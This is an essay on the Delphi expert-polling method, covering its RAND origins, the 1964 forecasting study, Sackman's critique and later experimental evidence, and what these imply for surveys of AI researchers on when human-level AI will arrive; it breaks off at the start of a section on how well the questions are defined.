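# Early critiques of the Delphi method and what they imply for surveys of AI researchers

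## What is a Delphi study, and how does an AI expert survey differ from it?

The Delphi method is a way of polling experts. Panel members answer a set of questions anonymously, receive a summary of the panel's answers, and then answer again, usually several times. Each pass of the questionnaire is called a round, and the summary is called the feedback. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, developed the method in the early 1950s, according to Khodyakov (2023) of RAND. His team found about 20,000 articles that use or discuss it. The method began in military planning and technological forecasting, but nearly two-thirds of these articles appeared in medical journals.

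Like the inventors of Delphi, people who survey AI researchers want estimates of what is coming from those who know the field best. Since the early 1970s they have asked when machines will match human abilities. In the same decade, critics of Delphi, above all Harold Sackman of RAND, attacked its vague questions, its choice of experts and the pressure on panelists to agree. Some of these criticisms could apply to any forecast based on expert opinion, but others apply only to methods with rounds and feedback, and most AI surveys have neither.

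### Why RAND wanted an alternative to the committee

Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, argued for Delphi on the grounds that long-range planners already rely on intuition. Governments plan schools, cities and weapons ten to fifty years ahead, and they have no tested theory for predicting what the world will be like by then. Gordon and Helmer argued that since intuitive forecasting is unavoidable, planners should at least collect it systematically from recognised experts. They thought even a slight gain in reliability over a casual guess would be worth having.

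The usual way to collect expert judgement was to seat the experts round a table. *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) lists the drawbacks: one persuasive person can dominate, people want the group's approval, and few like to withdraw an opinion they have stated in public. Delphi keeps the exchange of views but removes the meeting. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reduces the method to three features: the organisers pass on opinions without names, control what feedback the panel receives between rounds, and express the group's opinion as a statistic. Gordon and Helmer conceded that a panelist who learns where the others stand still feels a "milder form of anonymous social pressure".

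Brown describes an early experiment from the start of the 1950s, whose results became public only in 1962. Seven experts chose industrial targets for atomic bombing and estimated how many bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a given amount. They answered five questionnaires about a week apart and were interviewed after two of them. The largest estimate was about 100 times the smallest at the start and about three times the smallest by the end. Although their estimates moved closer together, the only target they all chose was the steel industry.

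### How a study runs

Brown explains the procedure through a question simplified from the 1964 study: what will the population of the world be in 2000?

The organisers first choose a panel, in this case specialists in demography, sociology and population growth. Brown called this "an intricate problem" even when the required expertise is clear. The organisers could judge experts by their standing among peers, their years of experience, their access to information or their own opinion of their competence, and may end up with different people depending on which measure they use.

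In the first round, each panelist gives an estimate and rates their own competence on that question from 1 to 4, compared with the other questions in the set. The organisers then sort the estimates from lowest to highest. The median is the middle estimate. The lower quartile marks off the lowest quarter of the estimates, and the upper quartile the highest quarter. The quartile range between them contains the middle half of the panel's estimates. A narrow quartile range means that half the panel gave similar estimates, which may still be wrong.

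In the second round the panelists see the median and quartiles, reconsider their estimates and give reasons. On world population, panelists with low estimates cited birth control, rising prosperity and deaths from war and disease, while those with high estimates cited better medicine and farming. In the third round the panelists receive a summary of these reasons and the new figures, and criticise the arguments they find unconvincing. In the fourth round they read the counter-arguments and give a final estimate. The organisers take the median of these as the group's answer.

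Khodyakov notes that some organisers stop a Delphi study after a fixed number of rounds, while others continue until the panel agrees. RAND researchers have also worked with modified versions that add a discussion between two rounds of rating. In one version, the panelists usually meet in person and so give up their anonymity, while in another they talk on anonymous online boards.

### The 1964 forecasting study

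T. J. Gordon, a RAND consultant, and Olaf Helmer, a RAND staff member, set up six panels, one each on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapon systems. Each panel answered four questionnaires spaced about two months apart. Eighty-two people took part in all, and a typical panel returned 14 or 15 completed questionnaires per round.

The panelists supplied much of the content themselves. In the first round, Gordon and Helmer gave the science panel a nearly blank page and asked it to list inventions and discoveries that the world urgently needed and could achieve within fifty years. They condensed the replies into 49 items. In the second round, the panelists divided 100 percentage points of probability for each item among a series of future periods. From each answer, Gordon and Helmer calculated the year by which that panelist thought the event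 had an even chance of having happened. They judged that the panel already agreed reasonably well on ten items, including reliable weather forecasts, and invited only strong dissenters to object. They chose 17 of the remaining 39 for further questioning, at their own discretion.

One of the 17 concerned chemical control over heredity, which geneticists would now call gene therapy or gene editing. It moved through the study as follows:

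| Questionnaire | Item, in short | Median | Quartile range | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Chemical control over heredity | 1993 | 1982–2033 | 51 years |
| Third | Feasibility of chemical control over hereditary defects | 2000 | 1989–2015 | 26 years |
| Fourth | Feasibility, not necessarily acceptance, of control over some hereditary defects by modifying genes | 2000 | 1990–2010 | 20 years |

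After the second questionnaire, a quarter of the panel put the even-chance year before 1982 and another quarter put it after 2033. Two rounds later, the middle half of the answers fell within two decades. With the fourth questionnaire, panelists also received the minority's argument for a later date or never. The minority argued that doctors would have to intervene in the embryo, which they could not reach until someone learned to grow a foetus outside the womb. The median stayed at 2000, and the upper quartile moved five years earlier, away from the minority's view.

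The feedback may not explain all of this, because several other things changed as well. The item narrowed from heredity in general to hereditary defects, and then to some hereditary defects. In the second round panelists assigned probabilities to periods, and in the third they named the years by which the probability would reach 50% and 90%. Some panelists left and others joined. Gordon and Helmer suspected that the sharper wording had helped to narrow the range, and they were even less sure why the median had moved.

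Simply asking the same questions again may also draw answers together. Brown reports a small RAND experiment, also from 1964, in which staff members estimated figures of the kind found in an almanac. One group received feedback over four rounds, while a control group answered twice without feedback. The feedback group reached closer agreement, but the control group's answers also converged. On the second round, the control group's median answers were just as accurate.

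Answers to the heredity item also converged more than usual. Its final quartile range was about two-fifths as wide as the first, compared with typically about five-eighths across all the repeated questions in four of the panels. Gordon and Helmer calculated that an event with a median date of 2000 would on average have quartiles of about 1988 and 2024, a span of 36 years. On some items the panels never converged. For a direct link between the human brain and a computer, the science panel's median was 2020 and its quartile range ran from 1990 to "never". One practical reason to report medians is that they can still be found when some of the answers are "never", whereas an average can't.

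Gordon and Helmer said that the outcome was in no way spectacular, so the study's fame probably owes more to its scope than to its results. Brown calls it the first application of Delphi to long-range forecasting. It covered more than 200 items, with dates for moon bases, ocean farming and personality-changing drugs, whereas the bombing experiment had addressed one military problem. Its sketches of the world in 1984, 2000 and 2100 could also interest readers who didn't care about the method. Others soon adopted the technique. By 1968 Brown could describe a study of educational innovations at UCLA, an experiment in business forecasting, and an exercise at TRW in which 27 technologists helped compile about 400 expected events with dates.

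### The surveys of AI researchers

The 1964 study was partly a survey about AI, since its automation panel gave dates for automatic translation and for a machine that could score above 150 on an IQ test. Polls devoted to AI followed within a decade. The earliest poll in the table below is known from a brief account by the AI researcher Donald Michie. *Michie Survey*, a page by the Berkeley research group AI Impacts, dates the poll to 1972 and leaves open whether Michie ran it. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported their own poll, hoping in part to see how opinion changes over time.

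The largest surveys are those in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) series, which AI Impacts and its collaborators have run since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 results together. The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025, putting new questions to the same panel every month or so. There are two newer sets of results. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) covers LEAP's eighth wave, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers a further survey.

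| Date | Survey and organiser | Population | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Poll reported by Michie; organiser uncertain | British and American computer scientists in or near machine intelligence | 67 |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | Participants in AI conferences, members of a Greek AI association, highly cited AI authors | 170 |
| 2016 | ESPAI, AI Impacts and collaborators | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 352 |
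| 2022 | ESPAI, AI Impacts and collaborators | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 |
| 2023 | ESPAI, AI Impacts and collaborators | Authors at six publication venues | 2,778 |
| Since June 2025 | LEAP, Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts, superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) and the US public | Over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters, 1,400 members of the public |
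| April–May 2026 | LEAP, eighth wave | The same panel | 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered the first wave |
| By 2026 | Newer survey, AI Impacts | AI researchers | 1,580 |

### What the surveys share with Delphi

A survey can provide evidence about its respondents or about the subject of its questions. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This finding is about what the researchers want, and they are the best authorities on that. Citing a survey's median date for human-level AI as a forecast, however, treats the respondents' opinions as evidence about the future, which is useful only if they know something about the future.

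Delphi and the AI surveys both rest on that assumption, and their organisers defend it in similar terms. Grace and colleagues argue that researchers' familiarity with AI and its history puts them in a good position to make educated guesses, though they grant that skill in AI research is not skill in forecasting. Gordon and Helmer had offered expert intuition as the best thing available until someone developed a proper predictive theory. They also distinguished forecasting, which meant mapping out possible futures, from predicting a single one. RAND still gives similar advice in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), where Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues urge planners to use forecasts of advanced AI to structure scenarios rather than plan around one date.

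The two kinds of study also ask similar questions. Half of the ESPAI respondents give the years by which a milestone (a future AI achievement) will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half give the probability that it will be feasible by certain years. Gordon and Helmer asked the same panel very similar versions of both questions, one after the other.

### What the surveys leave out

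The 2023 edition of ESPAI took two weeks. A pilot began on 11 October, the main mailing went out on 15 October and the survey closed on 24 October (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). The war panel of 1964, by comparison, had its first questionnaire in June 1963 and its last in January 1964. Each ESPAI respondent filled in one questionnaire, once, without seeing a summary of colleagues' answers, being asked to defend an outlying date or getting a second attempt. Müller and Bostrom likewise used a single web page with one "submit" button.

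In a one-round survey, the organisers can't fix their questions after seeing the replies. Gordon and Helmer could see from the replies and comments that panelists had read an item in different ways, and could reword it before asking again. AI Impacts has to catch such problems beforehand, and it tested its new questions in interviews with computer science graduate students and others. Its organisers also write the list of milestones, whereas the 1964 panels proposed most of theirs. LEAP is somewhat closer to the older practice because its panelists write out their reasons and its organisers have turned answers to open questions into items for a later wave.

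AI surveys instead have far more respondents. In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people answered the question about high-level machine intelligence, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is more than a hundred times the usual number of responses from a panel in 1964. AI Impacts showed each person only four of the 39 narrower tasks, chosen at random, but each task still drew about 250 estimates. With samples this large, the organisers can give different versions of a question to different people and compare the results, which would not work with 14 panelists.

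Sample size and feedback narrow different things, however. In a Delphi study, the quartile range shrinks because panelists change their answers. In ESPAI, the band of uncertainty around the combined forecast was thinner in 2023 than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues warn that this came from the larger sample. The larger sample made the estimate of the average view more precise, but the researchers' own views had not moved closer together.

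Repeated surveys also differ from Delphi rounds. Each edition of ESPAI draws on a new list of authors, so a change between editions reflects different people as well as different times. LEAP does go back to the same people. In its eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from nine months earlier about the size of AI's effect on society by 2040, on a scale where level 7 is a "technology of the decade" and level 8 a "technology of the century". The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and about three-quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. The institute wanted to know how opinion had moved over those months, whereas Gordon and Helmer counted the two-month gaps between rounds among the faults of their study, partly because panelists might change their minds for reasons unrelated to the feedback.

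A few researchers have applied the Delphi method itself to AI. At an AI conference in 1973, Oscar Firschein and colleagues presented a study of plausible AI applications and their effects. More recently, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. The experts rated 24 risks from AI, gave their reasons, saw their peers' responses and could then revise their own. They judged how probable and how severe various harms would be over the next five years, so the study has no date for human-level AI to compare with ESPAI's. It does show that a Delphi panel can be far larger than those of 1964. Saeri and colleagues chose the method partly because they think it reduces conformity among experts, whereas its critics in the 1970s said nearly the opposite.

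## What did the critics of the 1970s object to, and how were they answered?

Gordon and Helmer, who organised the 1964 study, were the first to criticise it. They ended their report with a list of objections, some of them from their panelists, and tried to separate the faults that a better-run study could avoid from those inherent in the method. Ten years later Harold Sackman, also writing for RAND, raised many of the same faults and concluded that governments and companies should stop using Delphi. Delphi's defenders replied, disagreeing with him as much about what the method was for as about how well it worked.

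### What Gordon and Helmer held against their own study

Some of Gordon and Helmer's objections concerned how they had run their own study. Panelists came and went, the rounds were too far apart, and perhaps most of the questions were ambiguous. No panel dealt with international relations. They thought researchers could fix most of this in a later study, for instance by signing contracts with panelists so that fewer would leave.

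Uneven competence among panelists was harder to fix. Each panel's questions covered such a wide field that nobody could be expert in all of it, so weaker answers diluted the best-informed ones. The organisers had made this slightly worse by counting answers from volunteers on other panels. They considered telling panelists to skip questions they felt unsure about, but preferred to have them answer every question and rate their own competence on each. They did not know how to compare different panelists' self-ratings or how much weight to give them.

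One panelist objected that a published forecast can affect the event it predicts. For example, if an authority announces that the United States is about to lose the race to the Moon, the country may redouble its efforts and win. Some people thought this made forecasting circular, since stating a probability would change it. Gordon and Helmer answered mathematically. Let x be the probability that the published forecast gives to an event, and let f(x) be the probability that the event would then have, in the forecaster's opinion. If publication makes no difference, f(x) is the same for every x. If the forecast tends to fulfil itself, f(x) rises as x rises, and if it tends to defeat itself, f(x) falls. In all three cases, as long as f has no sudden jumps, there is at least one value x₀ for which f(x₀) = x₀, so a forecaster can make a consistent forecast by announcing x₀.

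Suppose that f(x) = 0.8 − 0.6x. Announcing a probability of 80% would lower the actual probability to 32%, but announcing 50% would leave it at 50%. A forecast can therefore be correct even when announcing it affects the outcome. But a panelist who expects the forecast to have an effect may still shade an estimate to bring about a better future, and Gordon and Helmer admitted that this temptation was real.

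Critics also objected that medians and quartiles favour the majority, even though a lone panelist with an extreme view may be right. Gordon and Helmer replied that Delphi gives dissenters a chance to persuade the rest, so an extreme opinion should lose only if its holder fails to justify it. They admitted that they had fallen short of this, and that they should have pressed dissenters harder for their reasons and given the other panelists more opportunity to criticise those reasons. They also recommended research on how far opinions converge because of good arguments and how far because of social pressure, a question Sackman later claimed to have answered.

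Gordon and Helmer's general defence was that Delphi should be judged against the available alternatives. They thought that vague questions, uneven expertise and biased answers, which can spoil any use of expert judgement, affected less systematic methods at least as badly.

### Sackman's argument

Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, judged Delphi by the standards of social science. The US Air Force paid for the work through Project RAND. Barry Boehm, who was convinced that RAND should have evaluated Delphi long before, started the project. Sackman examined about 150 of the several hundred Delphi studies that then existed. His colleagues debated the draft in two "adversary" seminars, and Peter Weiner, who oversaw the final stage, insisted on a more balanced treatment. Sackman still ended the published report by calling for science to replace the oracles.

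Sackman confined his verdict to what he called conventional Delphi, because people had begun to call many different procedures Delphi. He meant the original RAND procedure and its close variants, which used repeated anonymous questionnaires and statistical feedback, without meetings.

He argued that any questionnaire gives dependable results only under the conditions in which its designers tested it. He reasoned that each use therefore repeats an experiment and should meet the standards that apply to experiments on people. He took these standards from a manual on educational and psychological tests that the American Psychological Association developed with two other professional bodies and published in 1966.

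Sackman expected two objections to this step. The first was that Delphi is not a psychological test. He answered that the manual deals with matters such as sampling and controls, which affect all research with human subjects. The second was that Delphi is a tool, and that people can use a tool without repeating the experiments that first showed it worked. Sackman agreed that this is true of a ruler or a voltmeter. A questionnaire is different, because its results depend on the wording, the instructions and the people who answer.

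The manual's most important requirements for forecasting are reliability and validity. A measure is reliable if repeating it gives similar results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A Delphi study could be reliable without being valid, for example if several panels all predicted 1990 for something that never happened. Sackman complained that organisers seldom checked for either. They published medians as forecasts without comparing them with later events, and he called the step from opinions to future events "strictly an act of faith". The manual requires test developers to warn users when nobody has checked a test's long-term predictions, and Sackman wanted the same warning on Delphi forecasts.

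Some practitioners pointed to experiments in which Delphi groups had estimated almanac figures well. Sackman thought these were irrelevant, since estimating a city's past population has little in common with forecasting a complicated event. He also mentioned an early forecast in which a panel of seven settled over four rounds on Adlai Stevenson as the winner of the 1952 presidential election, which Dwight Eisenhower won. One wrong answer to a question with two candidates proves little, though this forecast could be checked against the result.

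Sackman treated reliability less carefully than his standards would suggest. In 1969 McLoughlin had put the same 55 items to two groups of experts. For events expected before 1990, the standard deviation of the differences between the two groups' medians was 3.54 years. Joseph Martino, a leading practitioner of Delphi, took this as a sign of consistency. Sackman replied that the true median could lie seven years on either side of the one obtained, a 14-year band for events only about 20 years away. But the 3.54 years describes the gap between two medians, each with its own error. If both groups were equally prone to error, the standard deviation for one group would be 3.54 divided by the square root of 2, or about 2.5 years, and the band would be about ten years wide. That is still a lot of uncertainty, and it covers only how much one panel might differ from another like it, though both could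 be wrong by far more.

The survey of the literature left Sackman with about 200 criticisms, which he arranged under ten questions.

| Sackman's question about conventional Delphi | His answer |
|---|---|
| Is its idea of an expert scientifically sound? | No, and its claim to represent expert opinion is overstated |
| Are groups better than individuals, and private answers better than meetings? | Nobody has proved either claim, or the opposite |
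| Is the consensus genuine? | No, it is specious |
| Are the questions precise? | They are likely to be vague |
| Are the responses precise? | They are likely to be ambiguous |
| Are the results clear? | They probably compound the ambiguity |
| Does it produce considered forecasts or snap judgements? | Snap judgements, from unknown samples |
| Does anonymity make people more accountable? | No, it makes them less so |
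| Does it encourage disagreement and exploration? | No, it discourages both |
| Does it belong to a critical scientific tradition? | No, it is cut off from one and sets a bad precedent |

The answers about vagueness are hedged, while those about experts and consensus are flat denials. The report found considerable evidence that lay people and experts give indistinguishable results in "many" cases. *Delphi Critique* (Sackman, 1975), the book edition, changed "many" to "most".

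Sackman took a neutral position on whether private answers are better than meetings, but he read the evidence less neutrally. Supporters of Delphi often cited Campbell's 1966 dissertation, in which he randomly assigned graduate students to Delphi panels or discussion groups and asked them to make short-term forecasts of 16 economic indicators. The Delphi panels did better. Sackman replied that Campbell had handicapped the discussion groups. They had no leader, had to spend a fixed time on each indicator and had to vote at every meeting, whereas an ordinary committee could have elected a chairman and organised its own work.

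This was a fair criticism, but Sackman was less critical of a 1970 study that went against Delphi. Farquhar had compared Delphi with face-to-face discussion on a software estimation task, and Sackman reported that the face-to-face group did substantially better. OBrien (1978), in *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning*, a review of the research on Delphi, adds that the difference was not statistically significant. Sackman did mention the lack of statistical significance when some of Dalkey's results favoured Delphi.

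### What he recommended, and what he admitted

Sackman considered asking for higher standards in Delphi studies, but decided that the method's principles were too unscientific to repair. He recommended that institutions, companies and governments drop conventional Delphi until experiments had shown it to be sound. He conceded that it might have some value as an informal exercise for exploring ideas. He advised anyone who wanted to know what people thought about the future to hire social scientists trained in designing questionnaires.

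Sackman also wanted more open conflict between experts. He argued that where little is known, a study should bring out as many opposing views as possible, and that Delphi discourages them by asking only dissenters to explain themselves. One alternative he mentioned was dialectical planning, in which people argue for opposing plans. Another came from Michael Bedford of Bell Canada, who had found the written comments more useful than the numbers in his Delphi study of home communication services. Bedford went on to devise SPRITE (Sequential Polling and Review of Interacting Teams of Experts), which sets contrasting groups against each other and passes arguments between them instead of statistics. Sackman called for vigorous experiments on all such methods, so he wasn't claiming that they had already passed the tests Delphi had failed.

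He acknowledged two gaps in his case. He had not surveyed all the uses of Delphi, and he inferred the quality of the results from flaws in the method and from selected examples. It was therefore "suggested, but not proven" that most of the results were unreliable and invalid. He also had not compared Delphi with other forecasting methods, such as extending past trends or writing scenarios, because that would have been a far larger project.

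The second gap weakens Sackman's recommendation more than his criticisms. He advised replacing Delphi with questionnaire techniques that he called "demonstrably superior". They may well be better for finding out what people think, but he offered no evidence that they predict the dates of events decades away more accurately. His own argument implies that opinions about the distant future may be poor forecasts no matter how carefully researchers collect them.

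### Other critics

Pill had already criticised Delphi in 1971, suggesting that a technique so dependent on intuition might belong with metaphysics rather than science. He was also uneasy about using experts on social questions, where they supply second-hand information about other people's lives. OBrien reports that Pill compared this to *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society run by specialists. But Pill did not think Delphi was necessarily harmful, and he saw no reason why organisers shouldn't put their questions to "mere people" as well.

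Welty asked how an organiser could distinguish between levels of expertise, and whether expertise matters when the subject is a society's values. He repeated a study of how technology would change American values, using students in place of the original panel of senior scientists and science administrators, and found no significant differences between the two groups' judgements. This is a stronger objection to panels on values than to panels on technology, because an engineer may know which machines are feasible without knowing whether people will come to value privacy less.

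Weaver, whose work was mainly on education, thought Delphi studies published dates without the arguments that might give a policymaker reason to believe them. A median can't show whether panelists were reasoning or guessing, or whether they expected an event or merely hoped for it. He doubted that convergence made forecasts more accurate, and wanted to replace anonymity and statistical feedback with direct argument between experts. Sackman remarked that these changes would leave hardly anything of Delphi. Weaver still thought the method useful for teaching people to think about the future.

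In 1975 Hill and Fowles also published a critique of Delphi as a forecasting method, which, like Sackman's report, examined its reliability and validity. The critics did not agree on a remedy. Sackman wanted stricter measurement, while Weaver and Bedford wanted better arguments, and a study designed for one of these aims may do badly at the other.

### The replies

Helmer called Sackman's report a "singularly vituperative attack" based almost entirely on misconception. According to OBrien, the report provoked a whole issue of replies in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. The journal was not a neutral venue, since its senior editor, Harold Linstone, was then publishing a large book on Delphi with Murray Turoff, for which Helmer wrote the foreword. Helmer did concede that Delphi was open to many justified criticisms and that methods of collecting expert judgements needed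 more research. OBrien also cites Twiss, who thought that Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support but that nobody could wholly dismiss them, since RAND had published them.

A common reply was that Sackman had judged the method by its worst examples. Peter Goldschmidt agreed that many Delphi studies were poor, but distinguished between evaluating a technique and a particular use of it. This is a good answer to the complaints about vague questions and carelessly chosen panels. An organiser can test the questions beforehand and explain how they chose the panel, and the study will still be a Delphi study. Sackman's sample of 150 studies could at most show that organisers often failed to take these steps.

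It is a poor answer to his complaint about consensus, which does not depend on careless practice. Even in a perfectly run conventional Delphi study, panelists learn what the group thinks before they answer again, so their later answers are no longer independent. Experiments are needed to determine whether this helps or harms the forecast.

The reply also assumes that people can tell a proper Delphi study from a bad one. Linstone and Turoff (1975) chose not to begin *The Delphi Method* with a detailed definition, arguing that a method has stopped progressing once someone can define it exactly. This left room for new versions, but if nobody says what the method requires, its supporters can too easily disown any study that fails. Sackman had at least listed the features of the procedure he was attacking.

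A second defence was that Sackman had applied the wrong standard. Joseph Coates, who assessed the effects of new technology, argued that Delphi was for forming judgements about complex problems, and that Sackman had mistakenly treated it as a source of scientific data. This reply partly answers Sackman's demands about sampling. Under the test manual, authors should report such things as the age, sex and education of the people they tested, so that users know to whom the scores apply. A forecasting panel need not resemble any wider population, because its members are chosen for what they know. If one person understands a technology and 14 do not, a representative sample of the 15 would be a bad guide to the technology's future.

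Other parts of the standard still apply. A planner who receives a date needs to know how much it might change with a different panel, and whether anyone has tested forecasts that far ahead. This is true whether the date came from a psychological test, a committee or a computer model. Gordon and Helmer had declined to claim that their predictions were reliable, so on this point they were closer to Sackman than the later quarrel suggests.

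Defenders could also repeat Gordon and Helmer's argument that critics should compare Delphi with the alternatives. Coates saw Delphi as a last resort for problems that no adequate model covers. This reply succeeds against the recommendation to abandon Delphi, because a government that drops the method still has to decide which power stations to build, and will probably rely on a committee or one adviser's opinion. Sackman had not shown that either does better. But the argument gives no positive reason to trust Delphi, and even the best available forecast may be too poor to act on. Helmer claimed only that experiments had shown "a slight superiority" over other procedures.

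Linstone and Turoff instead described Delphi as a way of structuring communication so that a group can deal with a complex problem, and called it "more of an art than a science". On this view, accuracy is only one test of a Delphi study, which can also succeed by bringing out a disagreement or making people consider an argument they had overlooked, even if it never produces a date. Sackman had already accepted Delphi as an informal exercise, so the two sides disagreed little about studies of that kind.

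Problems arise when someone runs a study as a conversation and then cites it as a measurement. The 1964 report passed arguments between panelists, as a conversation would, but it also printed a median year for each event. Readers who use that year as a forecast can reasonably ask how accurate such forecasts are, and the fact that panelists found the exercise stimulating doesn't answer that question. Linstone seems to have recognised the danger, since his closing chapter in the book lists eight pitfalls, including illusory expertise, sloppy execution, overselling and deception. Sackman had made similar charges and thought they condemned the method, but Linstone presented them as mistakes to avoid.

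This defence doesn't apply to most surveys of AI researchers. ESPAI's respondents don't communicate with one another, so the survey can't improve discussion among them. It can only measure their opinions, which are then offered as evidence about the future. Sackman's standards therefore suit it rather better than they suited Delphi. ESPAI also draws its respondents from a defined population, so its organisers can reasonably be expected to answer his questions about sampling.

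### What the experiments showed

Experiments could help settle the argument over alternatives, but those OBrien reviewed in 1978 had conflicting results. Holland found that Delphi gave more accurate estimates than either a committee or a single questionnaire, and Van de Ven found that it produced more and better ideas than a face-to-face group. Gustafson and colleagues got worse results from Delphi, but their participants exchanged written feedback while sitting in the same room, which defeats much of the method's purpose. Miner compared three methods on a problem that needed both a technically good solution and the members' support, and Delphi came second for support and last for quality.

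How well Delphi worked also seemed to depend on the kind of problem. Van Gigch and Hommes tried it with counsellors and psychologists who recommended sentences to courts in California. The method removed the influence of status and tone of voice, and the participants reached a consensus on most cases after one round. The researchers still preferred a modified meeting, because the participants had fixed opinions that further rounds could not improve.

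OBrien even found little support for the value of anonymity. In 13 of 19 studies conducted between 1936 and 1974, people gave much the same answers to a questionnaire whether or not they were identified. But these studies compared signed questionnaires with unsigned ones, so they don't show what happens when someone has to disagree with a senior colleague face to face, which Delphi's inventors wanted to avoid. OBrien concluded that after a quarter of a century the technique's validity was "still unestablished". That is milder than Sackman's verdict, since it leaves open whether better research would vindicate the method.

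Much of the later research favoured Delphi. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed the experiments published up to then. They compared Delphi with "statistical groups", in which people answer separately and the researcher averages their answers. Delphi did better in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. Against ordinary discussion groups, it did better in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. They found no consistent advantage for Delphi over other structured methods.

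These scores are a reasonable answer to the charge that nobody had shown any benefit from Delphi. If Delphi and simple averaging were equally good, and each study were equally likely to favor either one, a result at least as lopsided as 12 to 2 in either direction would occur only about 1% of the time. The evidence that Delphi beats discussion groups is much weaker, because a result at least as lopsided as 5 to 1 would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The calculation ignores ties and the size of the improvements, and it treats the studies as independent.

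Rowe and Wright review the same evidence in a later chapter, *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, and their details on the 12 favourable studies make the first score less impressive. Five studies reported statistically significant gains, and two of these may have used the same data. In five others, Delphi was better more often than not, or by an amount that could have been due to chance. The remaining two found an advantage only in certain conditions. In one, Delphi improved forecasts of when an event would happen but not of whether it would happen. In the other, accuracy rose only among people who knew the subject.

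Most of these experiments also used a simplified version of Delphi. The subjects were often students, the questions often came from almanacs, and the feedback was usually an average with no reasons given. Rowe and Wright thought that a fuller version, closer to the original design, might do better. Using students may have made Delphi look worse than it is, since people can't learn much from an average of uninformed guesses. But few experiments have tested the fuller version. Like Goldschmidt's reply to Sackman, this argument also allows any poor result to be blamed on the version tested rather than on Delphi itself.

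The ordinary discussion groups were also simplified. Sackman had criticised Campbell for comparing Delphi with an artificial committee, and Rowe and Wright gave a similar warning about the experiments they reviewed. A laboratory group of strangers may lack the knowledge and working habits of a real committee, as well as the rivalries and differences in rank that make real committees go wrong. The score of 5 to 1 could therefore overstate or understate how well Delphi compares with real committees.

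### Feedback, reasons and repeated answers

Many of the comparisons with averaging have another weakness. Researchers often used the panel's own first round as the statistical group and measured whether accuracy rose in later rounds. This keeps the people the same, but it doesn't separate the effect of feedback from that of thinking again. Rowe and Wright describe two studies, by Boje and Murnighan and by Parenté and colleagues, in which control groups answered repeatedly without feedback. In these studies, feedback at best added nothing and may have made the judgements worse. RAND's small almanac experiment of 1964 had already produced tentative evidence of this.

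Such results give some support to Sackman's suspicion that statistical feedback produces agreement without understanding. Rowe and Wright tested this directly in 1996. Some participants saw the group's average before answering again, some saw other people's reasons but no average, and some got no feedback. Accuracy improved most in the group that saw reasons. Its members changed their forecasts less than the others did, but their changes tended to be towards the right answer, while the others' changes did not tend to make them more accurate.

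The charge of specious consensus seems fair for Delphi studies that return only a median, and less fair for those that make panelists argue for their estimates. Gordon and Helmer were right to regret not pressing harder for reasons. Rowe and Wright recommend giving every panelist's reasons along with the average, including those of panelists in the middle, because two experts can reach the same date by different arguments.

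Weaver wanted to go further and let the experts talk to each other. In the nominal group technique, members estimate privately, discuss their estimates and then make final estimates in private. Of the six comparisons with Delphi that Rowe and Wright list, two favoured the nominal group technique, one favoured Delphi and three found no notable difference. Face-to-face discussion may help people explain themselves, but it can also give the most talkative too much influence. Weaver's objection to anonymity is hard to defend on this evidence, although his demand for reasons looks sound.

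### What later reviews add

Later reviews have mostly repeated Rowe and Wright's favourable verdict but narrowed its scope. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of the field, says that Delphi gives more accurate forecasts than unstructured methods, but notes the cost of extra rounds and the risk that people will drop out. It also describes evidence that forecasts from two rival methods could be 50% more accurate than unaided judgement. One is group discussion, and the other is structured analogies, in which experts look for similar past situations and use their outcomes as a guide. Delphi can therefore beat an average or an unstructured meeting without being the best method available, as Rowe and Wright had also found.

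The limited evidence on long-term accuracy matters more for forecasts about advanced AI. *BARD* (2020), a paper on a method for group reasoning, describes the gains in Rowe and Wright's review as applying at least to short-term forecasts and estimates of quantities. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), which considers Delphi as one way for AI developers to assess risks, describes the gains similarly, but adds that there seems to be only one study of Delphi's long-term accuracy. It advises companies not to take Delphi results at face value.

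*Why Dead Ends May Remain Well-Trodden Paths* (2014), a conference talk on the history of Delphi, treated the method as an example of supporters continuing to defend an idea that others have identified as a dead end. This seems too harsh for Delphi's short-range forecasts, because experiments since 1975 have on balance supported the method. But its defenders still have very little evidence that it works for forecasts several decades ahead, which the 1964 study attempted.

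ESPAI uses what Rowe and Wright call a statistical group, which Delphi outperformed by 12 studies to 2. This suggests that ESPAI's organisers might get better estimates of near-term progress if they let some respondents exchange arguments and answer again. The result is much weaker evidence that another round would improve a forecast of machines doing every human job, since hardly any of these experiments tested forecasts that far ahead.

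## Is human-level AI defined well enough to be forecast?

Exchanging arguments won't help a panel much if its members have different events in mind. If one researcher gives 2035 for human-level AI and another gives 2080, they may disagree about how fast the field is moving, or the first may be thinking of a program that does office work and the second of a robot that performs surgery. Readers can't tell these explanations apart from the median. Sackman thought most Delphi studies had this problem and compared their questions to inkblots.

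### The inkblot charge

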